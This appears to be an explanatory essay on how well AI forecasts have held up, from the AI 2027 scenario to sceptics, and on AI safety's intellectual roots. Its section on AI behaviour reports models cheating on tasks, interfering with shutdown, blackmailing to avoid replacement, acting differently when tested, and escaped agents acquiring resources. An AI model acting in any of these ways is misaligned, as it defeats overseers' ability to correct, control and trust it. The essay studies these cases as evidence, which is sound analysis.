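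The scenario has a superhuman coder by early 2027, but Lifland's median was 2030. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, that will be only mild evidence against him. Still, the group named the scenario after its most likely year and should have expected people to remember that year. It added a note about its members' medians only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

### Grading the scenario's pace

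The AI 2027 scenario included many numbers so that people could check it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the pace of progress on each measure with the scenario's, and put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
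| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the measures. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power. The graders averaged by category instead, which made their own record look worse. The result for METR's time horizons was also ambiguous. Progress was 1.04 times the pace their model should have produced, but only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

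In the scenario, coding is automated about 21 months after publication and superintelligence arrives after about 33. At 65% of that pace, they would take about 32 and 51 months, putting automated coding in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. The authors thought the real dates would be somewhat later than that because they expected growth in computing power to slow.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, found that events were running only about a month behind the scenario's first predictions. But those predictions covered mid-2025, a few months after publication, so they were the easiest to get right.

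The blog Second Thoughts made the opposite complaint. It noted that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI was providing only 17% of the predicted boost to research, and that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. This was a serious objection because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. A reply on the blog pointed out that AI companies' revenue, which is harder to dismiss than benchmark scores, had since risen above the scenario's prediction.

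*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the pace at 70 to 90%, or about 75% as a single figure. Some of the improvement came from AI Futures Project dropping older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the worst misses.

The scenario's chapter on China had also failed. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and prioritises computing power, but this did not seem to have happened. The forecasters' largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they chose to measure it. They were more accurate about the gap between Chinese and American models, which they predicted would be six months and later measured at about seven.

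### How the authors' own dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced their group's new model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Kokotajlo and Lifland's personal median forecasts then moved earlier through 2026.

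| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Newer models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The first change followed from measurements, but the second moved the threshold, which is easier to adjust to suit a mood.

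In August the group added a method that uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2 and that an Automated Coder would bring it to about 20. The method assumes that the gain over working without AI, which is uplift minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. Forecasts using time horizons, revenue and a fuller version of the uplift model gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this agreement encouraging, but he had chosen the inputs to all the forecasts.

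On 5 November, METR (2026) estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

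The rest of the scenario depends on this measure, and Second Thoughts had found the scenario furthest behind on it. Being five months ahead here also undercut a main reason for the later dates of December 2025, which was that the group had come to expect less acceleration before AI fully automated coding. It does not mean that the scenario as a whole had gone from 75% of its pace to ahead of schedule.

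All the authors now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

### Sound updating or instability?

Forecasters should respond to new information, so revising a forecast is not in itself a fault. The early changes were also small compared with the forecasters' stated uncertainty. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by October 2070, so a two-year shift in the middle of that range is modest.

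The November change was much larger. Lifland went from a median of 2030 for an Automated Coder to expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is a harder milestone, in 2027. Suppose he had given the harder milestone a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. To raise that to 50%, he would need evidence almost six times as likely to appear if the milestone was that close as if it was further away.

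The evidence may not be that strong. Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Someone whose model gave a speed-up of 1.7 less than a 4% chance should also suspect that the true figure is below 1.7, since METR's range started at 1.3. Lifland and his co-authors looked for faults in their model, but they published quickly, reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong, and warned that the post might contain errors.

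In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) withdrew much of his earlier support for METR's findings. He thought Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments. If that power had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

He also distrusted informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with the latest model. Even a 7-fold speed-up would mean that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. OpenAI had asked its own researchers what they would trade, and their answers implied only about a 1.3-fold speed-up. Tadepalli also pointed out that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon master fields where it has to gather data from the outside world.

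The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the direction of the change but not its timing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he treated METR's findings as a description of what had obviously been happening. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he added that many people were making updates they should have made months earlier, and he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

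His complaint suggests a test. If forecasters can predict which way their next revision will go, they should make it now. The group moved its dates earlier at each of the three updates after January 2026, but this is weak evidence that it failed the test. Three revisions in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and the revision before them went the other way. The record fits forecasters who react to real news, sometimes too strongly, and does not yet show a consistent bias.

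In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster also changed his estimate. He first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then moved to slightly later dates after rechecking his numbers, and admitted that his views were not very stable. This instability is a reason to treat a difference of a year or two in any of these medians as noise.

### Company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written that autumn, judged that AI had not reached 90% on time, though the facts were complicated.

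Amodei gave a number and a deadline, which is more than most executives do, but he did not say whose code he meant. The share of lines that AI writes is also a poor measure of its usefulness. Anthropic's staff reported that AI was speeding them up by only 20 to 40% when it was already writing much of their code. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so Amodei was wrong mainly about the timing. That fits a rule of thumb from Todd, who found that what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

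Anthropic made a bolder forecast in the same month. It told the White House it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei had described such systems as working alone for days or weeks on any task a person could do at a computer.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to make this testable. It proposed that powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all of AI research, most remote scientific work within a given company, and most other remote office jobs. If AI clearly could do none of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast would have failed. Anthropic had given no probability, so Redwood assumed about 50% and put its own estimate at 6%. The two would score as follows:

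| Outcome | Anthropic's Brier score at 50% | Redwood's Brier score at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives in time | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| It does not | 0.25 | 0.004 |

If the forecast fails, that would be modest evidence against Anthropic. Someone who had trusted Anthropic and Redwood equally should then trust Redwood about twice as much as Anthropic (0.94 ÷ 0.5). If the forecast comes true, that person should trust Anthropic about eight times as much as Redwood (0.5 ÷ 0.06).

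Redwood also worked backwards from Anthropic's forecast to estimate what should happen along the way. Research engineers would be working almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and AI would automate research engineering by December. By those steps, the forecast is ahead of schedule according to polls of Anthropic's staff, but far behind according to answers from OpenAI's staff. AI has met one part of Amodei's description by proving theorems that mathematicians could not. But no public system can take over most remote office jobs, so the forecast will probably fail on a strict reading unless progress in the next few months is extraordinary.

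Redwood's sceptical forecast also had errors. It relied on METR's time horizons, which on the earlier trend would reach about 3 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but they reached that level in the spring. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* acknowledges a larger error, which was expecting AI to handle software tasks about four times as long as METR's when the results were easy to check. The actual figure was around twenty times.

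By early 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within about five years. Those forecasts run until around 2030.

### Sceptics

Zitron, who writes a technology newsletter and runs a public relations firm, has repeatedly predicted that AI would stop improving and that the companies behind it were in deep trouble. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, according to Luu, and Google's and Microsoft's also grew.

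Several of Zitron's other predictions were precise enough to be proved wrong. He called Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant by the end of 2025 so unrealistic that the company should fire its chief executive, but Gemini reached 750 million. He thought the coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion. In 2024 and 2025, he also argued that fundamental limits would keep language models from getting much better.

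Zitron gives no percentages, but his language implies near certainty. Luu estimated the implied confidence of some of his claims at 99.9999% or higher, and a forecaster that confident should almost never be wrong. A single wrong prediction at that level gets a Brier score of almost exactly 1, the worst possible. Averaging can hide such a miss, because a forecaster who also makes 99 safe predictions that come true will average about 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0.

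For that reason Luu left out predictions that were bound to come true, such as Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Other critics had counted that as a failure, although OpenAI did raise the money. Luu's sample has weaknesses too, because he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions and read the posts it linked to. He warned that his review almost certainly contained mistakes. But the failures he documented are large, and a different sample would need some striking successes to make up for them. A crash in AI companies' share prices could still prove Zitron partly right about the industry's finances, but not about the technology.

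Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has a more mixed record. In March 2022 he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and AI built on deep learning has since improved enormously. The title didn't define what would count as a wall, so his defenders can say that the models still make the kinds of error he described. He did better at predicting harms. In December 2022 he predicted that chatbots would be involved in people's deaths and that AI would mass-produce misinformation, and he counts both predictions as confirmed. Only the first was specific enough to test, because he set no threshold for misinformation and some was bound to appear.

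At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, which AI now does well, and writing Pulitzer-worthy books, which will be much harder to judge.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but to take decades to transform the economy, because companies, laws and habits change slowly however good the models are. So far AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, as they would predict, though most other forecasters expected the same. AI sales have grown faster than their view suggests.

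Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. This can't be confirmed until those decades have passed, but a sudden transformation would refute it at any time, so the prediction is risky. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are testable, but neither has a deadline. Their doubts about runaway self-improvement are harder to defend if AI really has made research at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. In that case, they will be right only if the gains slow down once the models have to learn from the outside world.

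## Does being right about AI capabilities make someone credible about AI catastrophe?

Forecasting AI capabilities well makes someone only slightly more credible about catastrophe. In the largest test so far, the people who were most accurate about the next few years were neither more nor less worried about human extinction than the least accurate. Claims about how AI systems will behave bear more directly on the danger, and the founding texts of AI safety did better on these than on dates. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports two of their main claims about behaviour, partly supports a third, and contradicts a fourth for present systems. But AI could behave in all the predicted ways without causing a catastrophe, so this record isn't enough to determine how likely one is.

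### Grading the early claims about behaviour

| Claim | Early source | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems satisfy the letter of a goal and miss its intent | Wiener, 1960; Bostrom, 2014 | Supported |
| They acquire self-protective subgoals | Omohundro, 2008 | Partly supported, but researchers dispute the cause |
| They behave differently when they believe someone is testing them | Bostrom, 2014 | Supported |
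| They take instructions with disastrous literalness | Yudkowsky, 2007; Soares, 2017 | Contradicted for present systems, untested for superintelligence |

Nick Bostrom called the first fault "perverse instantiation". In examples from Burden et al., one machine ends world hunger by killing people when they become hungry, and another looks for a cancer cure by experimenting on people against their will. Today's systems show the fault on a much smaller scale when they cheat to raise a score.

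In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of machine-learning research problems, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the user had wanted this behaviour, and it answered no each time. The OpenAI agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 also cheated on their tasks.

The second claim comes from Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper is the basis for the idea of instrumental convergence. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, warned models of a shutdown partway through a series of tasks. One model, o3, interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly instructed to allow it.

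Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the interference stopped once the instructions said that the shutdown took priority over the tasks. They thought the model had been trying to finish its work, not to survive. That explanation is close to Omohundro's theory, because he expected machines to protect themselves as a means to their goals, not out of fear of death. But he described a much stronger drive than one that a single clear sentence can remove.

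In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional office and gave them information about a plan to replace them. Several leading models used blackmail in most runs. The designers had left them few other ways to avoid replacement, so the result is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use. The attempt by OpenAI's escaped agents to acquire resources, by contrast, was not part of a planned experiment.

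AI experts disagree about whether people could keep control of advanced AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which 51% of respondents expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people contacted replied.

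On the third claim, Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that an AI might cooperate while it was weak and under observation, then turn on its makers once it was strong enough. Anthropic's office experiment supports the first half of this warning. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that the situation was a test. Newer models still show signs of recognising tests, which makes good test results less reassuring. The second half, that a model will wait until it is strong and then turn on people, remains untested.

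### Do language models refute the story of the literal genie?

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" describes the Outcome Pump, a device that grants wishes. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from the building's centre, and the device might grant this by throwing her out of it. Ten years later, Nate Soares gave a talk about the enchanted broom, which Wiener had also used as a warning. He said it was "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

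Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 counts against such stories because it usually does what people mean. He divided the problem into whether an AI can understand what people value, whether it can give people a usable judgement of how good an outcome is, and whether it cares about bringing good outcomes about. He accepted that Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had never doubted that an AI could do the first, and that the third remained unsolved.

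Barnett's criticism concerned the second part, which MIRI's writers had often described as hard. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". By 2023 anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Barnett thought MIRI should therefore conclude that alignment was somewhat easier than it had believed.

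Yudkowsky replied that critics had misread his essay, which was about how much information a system's preferences must contain before the system can safely be given great power. He used 13,333 yes-or-no answers as an illustration, and said he had always expected a superintelligence to know them. He argued that predicting what people would say about a burning building takes only knowledge, and that the hard part is making the system care. He compared this to David Hume's distinction between is and ought.

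Barnett answered that language models carry out instructions as people intend them, which takes more than predicting what people want. He allowed that Yudkowsky might have expected trouble only from systems far more capable than GPT-4. That would mean the theory had not been refuted, but Barnett then asked at what level of ability the trouble should start.

The early texts support part of each man's reading. They distinguished between an AI knowing what humans value and caring about it, but they also repeatedly presented misstated goals as a main source of danger. MIRI's expectations about language were plainly wrong. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a reader's line that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger of MIRI later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. This error matters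 for safety because developers can now use a model's understanding of human values while the model is still weak enough to correct.

METR's later results fit Yudkowsky's distinction better than the story of the genie. When o3 cheated, it could correctly state that the user had wanted something else, so it had not misunderstood the request. But o3 worked honestly in most of its attempts, unlike the machine in the early picture, which pursues one flawed goal regardless of the consequences. The results don't show which behaviour will prevail as models become more capable.

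How worrying this is depends partly on how closely an AI's aims must match human ones. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* suggests that leaving out one detail can ruin the outcome. A later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, argues that an AI's motives need not be human-like at all, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. The essay acknowledges that this gives no extra protection against an AI that only pretends to have acquired safe motives.

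### Does short-run accuracy go with more or less worry?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a direct test because it asked the same people about the next few years and about extinction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

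The Forecasting Research Institute then divided the participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero and could all be due to chance, so neither side can claim that good forecasters share its view of extinction risk.

This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant. The questions covered only the next two or three years, and many were about subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Simple rules did as well as individual forecasters, so the scores may not have measured much skill. A longer test with harder questions about AI could still find a connection.

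On the AI questions, the experts did better than the superforecasters, and they were also more worried. The product of the experts' probabilities for the four AI results (three benchmark scores and the Mathematical Olympiad gold) is about 65 times the superforecasters'. That ratio greatly overstates the experts' advantage, because faster progress in language models contributed to all four results. It also measures only how well each group judged the pace of progress, and differences in that judgment explain little of the disagreement about catastrophe.

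### Why the sceptics and the worried disagree

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. The worried group came through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and the wider effective altruism community. For eight weeks both groups read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

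The sceptics and the worried group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why their estimates stayed so far apart.

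Nor did they disagree much about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median worried participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the estimates break down roughly as follows:

Chance of catastrophe = chance of powerful AI × chance that it then causes a catastrophe by 2100

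Worried group: 0.88 × 0.23 ≈ 20%

Sceptics: 0.90 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.12%

The two groups almost agree on the first factor but differ about 170-fold on the second. If powerful AI arrived tomorrow and the sceptics raised the first factor to 100%, their estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%, unless the early arrival also changed their minds about the second factor.

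Being right about AI capabilities might well make someone credible about catastrophe, because the worried participants and the sceptics expected very different things after powerful AI. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought that many tasks would still need people, and that AI would need physical as well as mental abilities to do severe damage. A forecaster who correctly predicted how fast AI would go from matching people to dominating the world would deserve more trust about catastrophe, but nobody can have a record on that question yet.

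The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop deadly goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and it put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

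The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe damage to humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Severe damage included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Several sceptics considered even their own low estimates for this century alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

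The small change in their views is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. These scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. But the institute's project had only 22 participants, chosen for their disagreement, and it finished before most of the evidence on AI behaviour appeared.

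### Why extinction forecasts resist scoring

If everyone dies, nobody can score the forecasts, and this undermines the scoring rule itself. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is q and states a probability p. Normally, the Brier score she should expect is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

A forecaster's expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p, the probability of extinction she states, equals q, the probability she believes. But if extinction means that nobody calculates a score, only the term for survival remains. That term, (1 − q)p², is lowest when p is zero, whatever she believes. If humanity survives, someone who honestly says 20% will score 0.04, while someone who says 0% will get a perfect score of 0. Bets for money have the same defect. Organisers can instead reward people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, but that measures agreement, not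 accuracy.

Survival so far is also weak evidence against the warnings, because they mostly concern systems that nobody has built. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 but puts only half a percentage point of it before 2027. She gave survival until now a 99.5% chance, and a sceptic gave it almost 100%, so survival hardly favours the sceptic. It would count heavily only against someone who had expected an early disaster. Survival is also the only outcome people could ever observe, which further complicates using it as evidence.

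Years of AI progress without warning signs are better evidence about the risk of catastrophe than survival alone. If AI becomes far more capable and evaluators still find no ability to spread or evade shutdown, that somewhat weakens the case for worrying about catastrophe. But this evidence is only as good as the tests, which are less reliable when models can detect that they are being tested.

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates during the collaboration, and three of them cited the response of policymakers and the public as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in AI had started to support action. If new rules prevent a disaster, people who see only that nothing happened will think the original 60% was far too high.

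One sceptic cited the millennium bug as an example of a doomsday theory with little bearing on reality. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting computers that might have misread the year 2000, and few serious failures followed. The repairs prevented some failures, but countries that had prepared much less also had few serious problems, which suggests that the worst warnings were exaggerated. Countries can't be compared in this way for an extinction risk that they all share, so if no catastrophe happens, it will be hard to tell whether the warnings were wrong or the precautions worked. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating in advance what they expect both with and without a strong response.

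A single percentage also doesn't show how much of an estimate rests on ignorance. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, illustrates this with a die in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*. You know that one side has a star and that three others might have one. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 and 4/6, and giving one number would leave out that uncertainty. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI risk is of this kind. A range would express it more honestly, though a very wide range would be even harder to prove wrong.

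### What could still separate the two views

*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for new forecasting tournaments, observed that debates about the distant future often stall because people have no reliable way to weigh conflicting claims. The adversarial collaboration tried to address this by looking for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change estimates for 2100. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best ones. The table gives each group's medians, which may not fit together exactly because they come from different people.

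| Event by 2030 | Chance, worried group | Chance, sceptics | Worried group's risk estimate if it happens (if not) | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens (if not) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% (23%) | 1% (0.10%) |
| A developer tries to disable an AI costing at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% (18%) | 0.20% (0.12%) |
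| Four peer-reviewed examples of AI developing subgoals such as self-protection | 65% | 14% | 21% (21%) | 0.15% (0.10%) |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% (24%) | 0.12% (0.10%) |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% (32%) | 0.10% (0.10%) |
| The median superforecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% (17%) | 1% (0.02%) |

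The mathematics question shows that a correct forecast about AI capabilities can do little to make someone credible about catastrophe. AI had solved several famous open problems by late 2026, so the answer is almost certainly yes. The sceptics had thought a yes more likely than the worried group had, but it would barely change either group's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

The typical member of each group said that laboratory examples of self-protective subgoals would make no difference to their views, although the worried group was far more confident that such examples would appear. One worried participant thought them easy to produce, and a sceptic had already read a paper that claimed to have found one. People on both sides had discounted this kind of evidence before the experiments of 2025, which is a reason not to treat those experiments as decisive.

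The question about evaluators was among the most useful because a positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, while a negative one would slightly reassure the worried group, who half expected a positive finding. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The escape of OpenAI's agents comes closer to a positive finding than anything the sceptics expected, but it does not qualify because the agents did not evade shutdown.

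Graders might also count the same incident under the question about disabling an AI that seeks power, if they read that question generously. If they did, someone who had trusted both groups equally on that question should then trust the worried group six times as much (0.30 ÷ 0.05). This extra trust would apply to forecasts of similar behaviour, and only indirectly to forecasts of extinction.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. This may be because participants expected colleagues they trusted to respond to good evidence. Even so, the result means that much of the disagreement depends on whom people trust, and a public record of forecasts can change that only slowly.

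Some of the answers also look unstable. In a ten-minute forecast, the worried group gave a median 37% chance of existential catastrophe if AI first caused two escalating disasters by 2030. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, which was lower than their median if no such disasters happened. A disaster could show that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments into controlling it, and people may weigh these effects differently each time they think about them.

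Barnett proposed a more direct test of alignment. He imagined a model about as capable as a person at the 99th percentile on long computer tasks, able to do many remote jobs and pursue a goal over several months. If it did what people meant and let them shut it down or alter it, he thought this should count against Yudkowsky's theory. AI systems in late 2026 do not yet work reliably for months, and some of them still cheat. Barnett's view will gain support if cheating and interference with shutdown become rarer as models improve, including when the models have no reason to suspect a test, while Yudkowsky's will gain support if models instead become better at hiding such behaviour.

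When most of the collaboration's questions resolve in 2030, one group may turn out to have understood the decade's AI much better than the other. The Forecasting Research Institute has left open how much people should then trust that group's estimate for 2100.

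## Does an origin in singularity thinking count against AI safety's claims?

AI safety's origin in singularity thinking is a reason to check some of its claims more carefully, but it does not show that any of them are false. Critics have traced the field to end-times religion and eugenics, and described it as a close-knit community that funds and judges its own research. Much of this history is accurate. It weakens the case for estimates that people accept mainly because the community believes them, such as the probability of extinction, but does little to weaken the case for claims that outsiders can test. Singularity circles also helped start DeepMind and OpenAI, so some of their successful predictions are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem.

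### When does the origin of a belief matter?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the structure, which chemists confirmed by experiment.

Some academic research on doomsday movements also has an odd origin, because a sect's money helped to pay for it. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe the Panacea Society, whose members believed that the Garden of Eden had been in the English town of Bedford. The last member died in 2012, still waiting for Jesus to return. The charity that inherited the society's money set up a research centre on apocalyptic movements, which held a conference on AI in the society's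 garden. The source of the money is a poor reason to reject the conference papers.

The origin of a belief matters if it shows that people would hold the belief whether or not it were true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may be right, but its reading is no evidence of the temperature. Similarly, if a community would predict disaster whatever AI was like, its prediction is no evidence of danger. Critics who cite AI safety's origin in singularity thinking therefore have to show that it made the community insensitive to evidence. Even then, they have only removed a reason to take the community's word, and they still have to answer any arguments and experiments.

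### The comparison with end-times religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most careful version of this comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, a wish for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books on robotics and AI. His main examples, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, disliked the limits of the body and expected people to upload their minds into machines.

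The comparison fits those two writers well, but AI safety less well. People who believe in an apocalypse usually welcome it because it brings a new world. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council describes the same pattern in stories about AI, where upheaval is a necessary step towards paradise. The young Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar attitude and wanted the singularity as fast as possible. But most safety researchers want to prevent the upheaval, and many have no interest in leaving their bodies.

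In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci asked why anyone should believe the latest promises when no apocalyptic vision had ever come true. He accepted that people can measure technical progress, which makes it a better basis for prediction than a vision, but he doubted that the trends would continue. He pointed to Kurzweil's job at Google around 2018, building software that suggested email replies, and thought godlike machines were much further from that than their advocates admitted. Language models have since gone from suggesting replies to proving theorems, but mind uploading still looks as remote as he thought.

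Past failed predictions are a fair reason for initial doubt, but how much depends on which predictions count as similar. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, calls AI doomsayers a "millenarian death cult" and compares them with the population forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) then used a computer model to support similar fears. Recht thinks charts and simulations give such fears an illusion of objectivity.

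Ehrlich was wrong, but the main scenario in *The Limits to Growth* put the collapse in the 21st century, so it is too early to judge. Recht also finds much the same language in climate activism, which he has more sympathy for. If well-founded warnings and failed ones use the same language, we can't tell from the language which kind AI safety's warnings are.

Recht has a better objection, which holds even if the forecasts are accurate. He borrows the phrase "technologies of hubris" from Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and policy. When experts put numbers on a risk, they can make a choice about values look like a technical question that only they may answer. That is a good reason not to let an estimate of extinction risk settle policy by itself.

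### The charge of eugenic roots

In 2024 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who had objected to the pause letter, and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space, "Rationalism" here means the community around LessWrong, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. Torres spent ten years in this movement before turning against it.

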